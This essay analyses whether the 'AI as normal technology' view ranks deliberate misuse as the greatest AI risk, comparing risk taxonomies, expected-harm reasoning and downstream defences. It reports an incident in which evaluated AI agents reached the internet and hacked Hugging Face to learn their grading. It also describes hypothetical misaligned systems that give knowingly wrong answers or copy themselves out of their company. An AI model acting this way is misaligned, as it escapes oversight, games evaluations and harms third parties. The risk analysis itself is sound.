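# Does the "AI as normal technology" view rank misuse as the greatest AI risk?

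## The normal technology view and the question about misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view of artificial intelligence (AI) as normal technology in an essay of that name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform economies and societies, but that this will take decades, as people and organisations gradually adopt it, and that people can keep control of it along the way. They argue against a rival view in which AI develops into a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything and perhaps beyond anyone's control.

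People who see AI as a normal technology still worry about it. Others often assume that they worry most about deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist consulting a chatbot about pathogens or a fraudster sending thousands of machine-written scam emails. Do Narayanan and Kapoor rank misuse first? The answer matters because governments and research funders write laws and spend money based on which dangers they think are largest, and a measure against one danger can make another worse.

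Whether nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who may obtain powerful AI, reduces risk depends on which danger is greatest. The policy includes export controls, licences to build AI systems, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the great danger is a superintelligence, it helps for governments to have only a few developers to watch. If the danger is that a few companies grow too powerful, the same policy makes it worse by reducing competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also covers open releases, which spread power more widely. That is useful if AI is a normal technology but reckless if a superintelligence is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between the two camps will work, so a legislator needs to know what each camp fears.

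Mislabeling the view also leads to misdirected criticism. If Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that misuse is the greatest AI risk, refuting that claim does not refute them. They have had a similar problem before. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central point of dispute. He was surprised that their essay barely mentioned it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that the point is not central for them at all and that Alexander had mostly talked past them.

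### Three claims and a causal chain

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and, according to the digital rights group EFF, directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. He and Kapoor, who is also at Princeton, wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* and a newsletter of the same name. They renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in September 2025. Despite the older title, they reject the label "AI sceptics". They place their expectations for AI's effect on labour near the aggressive end of economists' predictions.

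The essay's title stands for three claims. The descriptive claim is that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind is a poor guide to its effects on society. The predictive claim is that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, which Narayanan and Kapoor offer as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. The prescriptive claim is that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from the analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate study.

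The normal technology view rests on an account of how a technology comes to affect people. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one of them. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A delay at any stage delays all the later ones.

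Most of the evidence for the delays is historical. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the layout of their factories around the production line, which changed whom they hired and how they trained them. Within AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving better, but this process took more than two decades because nobody could safely test cars that drove badly on public roads at scale.

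Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for generative AI are older and easier to dispute. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as rapid and faster than that of the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to the comparison with the computer, because it ignores how much each person uses the technology and how expensive a computer once was. Part of this dispute is about what to count. A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of phones long before it changes how a hospital makes decisions, and the essay's argument depends mainly on the second kind of change.

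In the normal technology view, harm, like benefit, arises mainly when somebody deploys an AI system and only secondarily when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this the core of their thesis when they restated it in the September 2025 guide. The chain from a gain in capability to an effect on society is long, so individuals, companies and governments can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor count anyone who shares this causal picture as holding the normal technology view, whatever effects that person expects.

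They also warn against taking "normal" to mean "harmless" or "predictable". Few observers foresaw the spread of AI companions or the cases of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter their users, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not happened when they wrote. They treat their argument about the economy as largely separate from their argument about safety, so a reader may agree that offices and factories will change slowly and still doubt that people will find AI easy to control.

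### Why they doubt superintelligence

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the term "superintelligence" puts the focus on intelligence, when what matters for safety is power, the ability to change one's environment. They say intelligence has no definition that would let anyone rank a mouse, a person and a machine on a single scale. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI adds to both. People who fear losing control of AI reason that rising capability gives AI systems power, and that enough power puts them beyond control. Believers in superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to keep even very powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan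 and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can limit the power that results. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a set threshold.

In 2025 they held that this argument would apply even if AI became self-improving. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was more conditional. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example, thereby conceding that it could overturn the framework. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, then announced a non-profit laboratory, STABL, which will among other things measure progress towards self-improvement. In its first tests, AI agents tried to carry out open-ended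 AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The three founders still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They want resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and limit harm, to become the central defence, with alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences.

### Four kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss five types of risk. One of them, the arms race, is a situation in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight and so cause accidents. Since accidents are already one of the five, four basic kinds of harm remain to be ranked.

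Misuse, in the narrow sense, occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm that the developer did not intend. A criminal who has a chatbot write a convincing email from "the IT department", in order to steal an employee's password, is misusing it. (In a wide sense the word can also cover lawful uses by which companies or states pursue their own interests at other people's expense.)

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or is badly deployed. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

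A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, even though no person means harm. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it runs through traffic and shoplifts them. The robot is working properly and has followed the command, but the command left out some of what its owner wanted. This everyday form of misalignment is a nuisance, while the dispute over superintelligence is about a catastrophic form.

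Systemic risk is large-scale social harm that no single AI system causes. For example, translators and copywriters have already lost substantial work to AI. A client who switches to machine translation to save money commits no crime, and the software works as intended, but the profession still shrinks. Narayanan and Kapoor also list inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power as systemic risks.

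### Two published ways of dividing the field

Other writers categorise AI risks differently. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Kapoor belonged to the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though the report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. Google DeepMind's scheme, set out by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

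Applied to the four everyday examples, the definitions give the following results.

| Example | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal has a chatbot write a phishing email | Malicious use | Misuse |
| A medical tool misses cases of sepsis | Malfunction | Mistake |
| A robot shoplifts paperclips | Malfunction | Misalignment if the robot knows that its developer did not intend theft; otherwise a mistake |
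| Translators lose their work | Systemic risk | Structural risk |

The two schemes differ in the middle rows. Bengio and colleagues put unreliable systems and loss of control over AI in one category, as two kinds of malfunction. Shah and colleagues separate them, because they group risks by the defence each needs, which depends on who the adversary is, if there is one. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. A mistake involves no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary testing does much to prevent that kind of error, but a system that misleads its overseers needs the precautions a company would take against an untrusted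 employee. Shah and colleagues add that their areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a human criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

These choices affect any ranking built on them. Bengio and colleagues put faulty software and runaway AI in one of their three categories, so misuse has to outweigh both combined to come first. The DeepMind scheme separates them, so misuse only has to outweigh each one, which is easier. Bengio and colleagues do not say which category is the most dangerous. Malicious use fills about half of their chapter on risks, but this is weak evidence of its relative danger because they limited this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

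Shah and colleagues do make one comparison. They judge that mistakes are significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm to humanity, so they leave mistakes out of their research programme. They also leave out structural risks, but because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to create. Their focus on misuse and misalignment therefore reflects both which risks they fear and which they think a developer can fix.

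Doubt about superintelligence might seem to make misuse the greatest AI risk. The AI catastrophes that people most often describe involve either a machine that escapes control or a person who means harm, and ruling out the first leaves only the second. Terrorists, fraudsters and hackers can also do damage with AI far short of superintelligence, so a doubter has no obvious reason to fear them less.

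## What it means to rank a risk first, and the order the essay gives

Whether someone ranks misuse first depends on what "first" means, and it can mean at least five things. The top risk could be the one most likely to happen, the one that would do the most damage if it happened, or the one with the greatest expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. It could also be the greatest risk when only catastrophes are counted, leaving aside slower and more ordinary harms, or the risk that most deserves governments' effort.

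These meanings often disagree. In the example below the figures are fictional and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Risk | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Accident | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| AI takeover | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Systemic harm | 90% | 100 | 90 |

In the table, systemic harm is by far the most likely risk and has the greatest expected harm, while an AI takeover would be the worst event. Among the three catastrophes, misuse has the greatest expected harm, at 20. Someone who accepts these figures could therefore truthfully call misuse the greatest catastrophic risk from AI. The claim would become false if a journalist dropped the word "catastrophic", because systemic harm has more than four times the expected harm of misuse.

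Where governments should put their effort depends on what the effort would achieve as well as on the harms in the table. Suppose that for the same money a government could either halve the chance of a misuse catastrophe or reduce systemic harm by a tenth. The first would save 10 units of expected harm and the second 9, so the money should go to misuse even though systemic harm is the larger problem. If the same money could reduce systemic harm by an eighth, it would save about 11 units and should go there instead.

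Misuse's lead among the catastrophes is also fragile. It depends on the chance of a takeover, the figure people know least about, and a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in that chance would alter the ranking. At 0.02%, takeover would tie with misuse. At 0.03%, its expected harm would be 30 and it would overtake misuse, and at 0.09% it would tie with systemic harm.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the arithmetic

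Narayanan and Kapoor would not fill in such a table. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a reference class (a set of similar past events) or a precise model of the thing in question, and that AI risk has neither. They had made this case at length in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which deals with forecasts of human extinction.

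Car insurers have a good reference class in the past accidents of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is accurate enough to run a business. People who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict the main unknowns, which are whether developers will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

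A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some researchers have tried to model one part of the problem by assuming that a humanlike AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

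That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts estimated extinction risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave figures close to zero. If the fictional table used either median as the chance of a takeover, the expected harm would be 3,000 or 380, far more than for any other risk in the table.

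Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. In the table, the order of misuse and takeover depends on whether a probability is one in 10,000 or three in 10,000, and nobody could detect a forecaster's bias at that level.

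Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying a risk's probability by its severity. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent every future life. AI takeover then ranks first at any probability above zero, and no evidence about terrorism or inequality could change that ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite.

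A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably make the risk worse, if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer partly that the burden of proof is on whoever asks for restrictions, who must defend the risk estimates, because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. That may be a sensible rule for legislators, but it does not show that the risk is small.

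Narayanan and Kapoor reject the arithmetic, but ranking one group of risks above another still means weighing likelihood against severity in some way. They do this in words, so a reader can examine their reasons but has no calculation to check.

### Ten pairs of risks

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay covers five types of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse, catastrophic misalignment and systemic risks. A complete ranking would order all ten pairs, but Narayanan and Kapoor order only some of them.

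"AI as Normal Technology" makes its strongest comparison when it says that systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones" if AI is normal technology. "The catastrophic ones" are the four other risks it has just discussed, including misuse. The essay gives this weight to systemic risks because they come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying instabilities that society already has. This cannot mean that systemic risks would be the worst if they happened, because the essay places them below the level of catastrophe and considers them unlikely to threaten human existence. The closest of the five meanings is greatest expected harm, judged without numbers.

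The sentence is about catastrophic misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how ordinary misuse, such as scam emails, compares with inequality or job loss.

Narayanan gives the same priority as advice in a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, whose slides are on the World Bank's website. He tells policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". On society's readiness for catastrophic risks, he says there is work to do "but we're on track". He also recommends protecting the free press and fair labour markets, which he describes as the best defence against catastrophes too. If that is right, a government need not choose between the two kinds of risk when it spends money, and it matters less which most deserves effort.

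Narayanan and Kapoor also write that catastrophic misalignment is "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. This distinguishes it from accidents, arms races and misuse by the kind of uncertainty involved, but doesn't establish how much harm each risk might do.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes a narrower comparison in its discussion of accidents. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device. If the agent misbehaved, people could lose data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would be little comfort. The essay acknowledges that this could happen but calls such concentration of power a bigger problem than the possibility of accidents. This fits its general ranking, since it lists concentration of power among the systemic risks. However, this comparison is not conditional on AI being normal technology, so it may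 hold more widely.

| Pairs | What Narayanan and Kapoor write |
|---|---|
| Systemic risks against each of the other four (four pairs) | Systemic risks are far more important, if AI is normal technology |
| Catastrophic misalignment against accidents, arms races and misuse (three pairs) | Misalignment is the most speculative |
| Misuse against accidents | No comparison |
| Misuse against arms races | No comparison |
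| Accidents against arms races | No comparison; they treat arms races as a cause of accidents |

"AI as Normal Technology" ranks only some of the risks against each other. It places misuse below systemic risks but never places it above accidents or arms races, so putting misuse first among the catastrophes is the reader's own inference.

The tone of the discussion doesn't imply a ranking either. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about all three risks. They expect market pressure to prevent many accidents and safety regulation to address those it doesn't. For arms races, they recommend regulation sector by sector, and they point out that safer self-driving car companies have done better in the market. They want to strengthen existing defences against misuse, such as email filters. Their claim that training a model to refuse harmful requests will never be an adequate defence against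 misuse sounds gloomier, but they conclude that the main defences belong elsewhere.

The essay comes closest to ranking misuse first with a sentence in its policy section about people using AI for their own ends. Whether that sentence counts depends on how broadly one defines misuse.

### What "speculative" means

Every risk is speculative in the everyday sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor use the word more narrowly, for a risk whose true value may be zero and where research could find out whether it is. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so unless somebody intervened the true odds were 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because an analyst who gives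 it a 10% chance in the next decade is mostly expressing the unpredictability of future events, which further observation is unlikely to remove.

"AI as Normal Technology" puts catastrophic misalignment with YR4 because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may be false. One is that an organisation would give great power to a system that takes orders too literally, although such a system would probably have failed at less important jobs first. According to the essay, research can show whether such assumptions hold for the AI systems that people are building or planning.

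A speculative risk can still be large, and astronomers had good reason to keep tracking YR4. Calling a risk speculative is also different from saying that there are no reference classes or models for estimating it. Astronomers could calculate the risk from YR4 even though it was speculative. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative too, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can calculate its risk. The risk of an attack with biological weapons made with AI's help is equally hard to quantify, but they accept that the risk of bioweapons is real. This makes misuse a better-established risk than misalignment, but not necessarily a larger one.

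The asteroid comparison is weak because YR4's path did not depend on anything people believed or did, while the chance that an AI system escapes control depends partly on how developers will build and guard it, which they have not yet decided. Another reader commented on the 2024 essay that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody acts, but that there is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving a product. The commenter took this as a further reason to distrust extinction forecasts. The same point also makes misalignment look more like nuclear war than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, since researchers might show that one way of training AI is safe but cannot establish in advance whether every developer will use it.

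### Conditions on the ranking

The comparison between systemic and catastrophic risks holds only if AI is normal technology, so it only partly answers the question for anyone who is unsure about that. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI won't be normal, and a 5% chance of a takeover in that case. The overall chance of a takeover is then at least 0.5%. In the fictional table, its expected harm would be at least 500, more than five times that of systemic harm. The reader could agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about a world of normal AI and still rank takeover first. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the invented probabilities, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because an order that holds under one assumption need not hold overall.

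Narayanan and Kapoor's aim of describing the median outcome also matters, because median outcomes rarely include catastrophes. If the three catastrophes in the table are independent, there is about a 97% chance that none of them happens. The median future therefore contains only systemic harm, even if a misuse catastrophe would be a thousand times worse. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss unlikely disasters, so their ranking doesn't come only from looking at the median. Still, anyone who starts by asking what will probably happen is likely to rank slow social harm first.

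The essay also leaves a gap by excluding military AI. Armed forces might use AI to attack deliberately, deploy it carelessly or race their rivals to field it, so including military AI could increase the assessed risks of misuse, accidents and arms races. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern, but they don't say where it would fit in the order.

### What they have written since

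In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ranked systemic risks highest but presented resilience, their main policy, chiefly as an answer to catastrophes. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with "more diffuse risks".

Narayanan's keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026 was mainly about the future of work. He made an exception for recursive self-improvement, saying that people should take it seriously but that he was not losing sleep over it. The exception matters here because ranking systemic risks above catastrophic ones presupposes that AI is normal technology.

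Two months later, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a fuller statement on safety, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In the most prominent incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents being evaluated reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the best approach to AI safety is to identify particular risks and build defences against each. They call cyberoffence, the use of AI to break into computer systems, "one urgent risk", because agents can carry it out on their own. They also want investment in defences against biological risks and risks from military AI, a subject they had earlier set aside.

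By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had become more worried about cyberattacks. In 2025 they had written that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, but they now thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. They were not certain, but they considered the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action. This makes cyberattacks a higher priority for governments now, but it does not make them the greatest risk, since a smaller risk can need attention sooner than a larger one. In summarising their argument, Kapoor and Narayanan do not compare cyberattacks with inequality or any other systemic risk.

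Cyberoffence can also fall into more than one category. A criminal who directs an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers is misusing it, but the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. A government could therefore worry most about AI-driven hacking without ranking misuse first.

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up. They note that the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. But they concede that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Both concessions concern accidents and misalignment, so if the concessions change the order of the catastrophic risks at all, they raise those two relative to misuse.

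## Deliberate misuse: its boundary and its weight

The best support for the claim that Narayanan and Kapoor rank misuse first is a sentence in the policy part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they write that they worry more about "risks that arise from people using AI for their own ends". Their examples begin with terrorism, followed by cyberwarfare and the undermining of democracy. A reader who stopped there could reasonably conclude that they fear people misusing AI more than AI itself misbehaving.

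The list ends, however, with "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities", which Narayanan and Kapoor call the most common case. A firm that uses AI to exploit its workers may not have broken any law. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such firms alongside terrorists because both use AI for their own ends, and because the recommended remedy is the same: building resilience by preventing power and resources from becoming concentrated in a few hands.

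The sentence comes straight after a description of how defence against superintelligence would require humanity to unite and put AI under central control, so Narayanan and Kapoor mean that these risks worry them more than a superintelligence does. The comparison leaves out accidents, so it doesn't rank misuse above them. The sentence also closely resembles their reason for ranking systemic risks highest, with terrorism and cyberwarfare added.

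### Narrow and wide misuse

Whether all the items on the list are misuse depends on how the word is defined. In the narrow sense, misuse is deliberate harm by someone that the developer did not intend. The wide sense also includes harmful but lawful uses by companies and states. The word "misuse" does not appear in the sentence about people's own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor use it elsewhere in something close to the narrow sense. Their examples are phishing, hacking and bioweapons, and they say that misalignment differs from misuse because it involves no user with bad intentions.

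A phishing gang that uses a chatbot is a clear case of deliberate misuse. Its members want to steal, they know their victims will suffer, and the chatbot's developer did not build it for them.

State surveillance is harder to classify. If a government follows its critics using cameras and face-recognition software designed for that purpose, the developer intended the harm, so this is not misuse in the narrow sense. It is misuse if officials have an ordinary chatbot sort through intercepted messages against its developer's terms of use, though the critics are no better off in the first case than in this one.

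Suppose a delivery company uses AI to estimate the lowest pay each driver will accept. This is misuse only in the wide sense, because the developer sold the software for this purpose and the company's managers would be just as happy to cut delivery costs without hurting anyone.

A lawful but addictive product, such as a video app that selects clips to keep people watching, is hard to call misuse even in the wide sense. The company profiting from the AI may also be its developer, in which case it is using the AI as intended. The people who suffer are also the ones who chose to use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar case, social media feeds, but as an example of an arms race in which TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They add that researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds cause.

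| Case | Narrow misuse? | Wide misuse? | Where Narayanan and Kapoor put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang sends phishing emails | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| A state runs mass surveillance | Only if the developer did not intend this use | Yes | Systemic risk |
| A firm uses AI to push down wages | No | Yes | Systemic risk |
| A company sells a lawful but addictive product | No | Yes, if the product does harm | They discuss social media feeds under arms races |

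Misuse in the wide sense covers so much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic risk that it would rank first for them almost by definition. But people who call misuse the greatest AI risk usually mean misuse by terrorists, fraudsters and hackers, so only the narrow sense matters for their claim.

### Why they want defences downstream of the model

Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such refusals are brittle and that better training is unlikely to fix this, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

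"AI as Normal Technology" uses a phishing attack on employees of a large company as its main example. The attacker scans social media profiles to find employees who have revealed a lot about themselves. A language model then writes each of them a personal message, and the attacker uses the passwords they give away. A marketing department might also ask a model for a persuasive, personalised email. The model receives only the request for an email, because the plan that makes the attacker's email harmful exists only in the attacker's own software.

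A developer must then either make the model refuse to write persuasive emails, which makes it useless to honest marketers, or let it write them for criminals too. The developer could give the model more context for judging a user's intent, such as access to the user's personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have access only to what it needs. It would also give thieves a new way to get at the data.

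Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Engineers developed these over decades against human attackers, and most of them work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger programmes for finding software flaws, to defend against hacking, and checks on purchases of the materials for bioweapons. They still see some use in training models to refuse, since it reduces harmful and biased answers and slows casual attackers.

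The argument fits phishing emails better than some other crimes. Someone who asks how to make a virus deadlier has few innocent reasons for asking, and even in the phishing example, logging into accounts with stolen passwords looks suspicious by itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also compare a customer's requests over several weeks, which might reveal a phishing campaign that no single email would. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by splitting the work among several providers or downloading an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about determined attackers, but refusals and monitoring may stop more of the others than their example suggests.

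The case for downstream defences against misuse doesn't depend on how much harm misuse does. Email filters would be a good place to stop phishing whether AI-written scams cost a country a million dollars a year or ten billion. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend downstream defences against misaligned AI, a risk they consider much more speculative, so we can't infer from their choice of defence which danger they think is larger.

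The size of the danger depends partly on how well downstream defences work. AI adds little to the problem if filters catch machine-written scams as reliably as handwritten ones, but it adds a lot if criminals can use it to write thousands of different messages that get past the filters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing defences to need strengthening, but their argument about context doesn't establish how much.

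### Claims about the size of the danger

Two other claims in the essay bear more directly on the size of the misuse risk, and one is about bioweapons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real, and they expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk any more than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. They add that existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use chatbots.

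Even if the defences work as well as before, they may have more attackers to stop. Suppose one in 20 competent plots gets past the controls on materials. If AI doubles the number of competent plots, the number of successful attacks doubles too. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. They would be glad if fear of AI led governments to spend more, but they think relabelling old risks as AI risks, and giving priority to measures aimed at AI, would be highly counterproductive. A government could agree that old risks should not be relabelled and still believe that AI makes a biological attack more likely.

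The other claim, about hacking, is that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. Google, for example, had added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it breaks. The models helped Google find potential flaws in open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that restricting AI would take such tools away from defenders, while motivated attackers trained their own. They made this argument on the condition that the balance between attack and defence did not change.

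Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, but they never say this about misuse. Still, the claims about biology and hacking are both reasons to give misuse less weight. If terrorists could already find what they need online, and if AI helps software companies at least as much as it helps hackers, then misuse of AI adds little to existing dangers.

AI's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already made possible. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the concept when discussing how to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, and their comparison between AI and the internet relies on the same idea.

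Counting only the added harm can make misuse look much smaller. Suppose fraudsters stole $100 million a year by email before chatbots existed and now steal $110 million, $80 million of it through scams that chatbots wrote. Counting every fraud that involves AI gives $80 million, but the marginal risk is only $10 million because most of these frauds would have happened anyway.

An AI takeover could not happen without AI, so all of its harm is marginal and none of it is discounted. Counting only marginal harm therefore lowers the weight of misuse relative to misalignment.

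Discounting risks that exist without AI should also count against some of the systemic risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest. Inequality is much older than AI, and they describe AI as amplifying instabilities that society already has. If bioterrorism is not an AI risk because terrorists could manage without AI, it is hard to see why inequality should be one when employers could produce it without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI will add far more to inequality than to terrorism. That may well be true, but it is a claim about degree, and they support it mainly with a parallel to the Industrial Revolution.

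The answer also depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, each might add just 10% to the harm and seem acceptable. After ten such models, the harm would be about 2.6 times its starting level. Comparing what people can do with AI to what they can do with only the internet avoids this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison for bioweapons.

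### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet together with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI, so any difference between the groups would measure what AI added. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the trial tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards.

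Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and the participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. When four of the tasks were broken into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

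Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because cell handling is easier to show on video than to describe in text. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice is unlikely to notice. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

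So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

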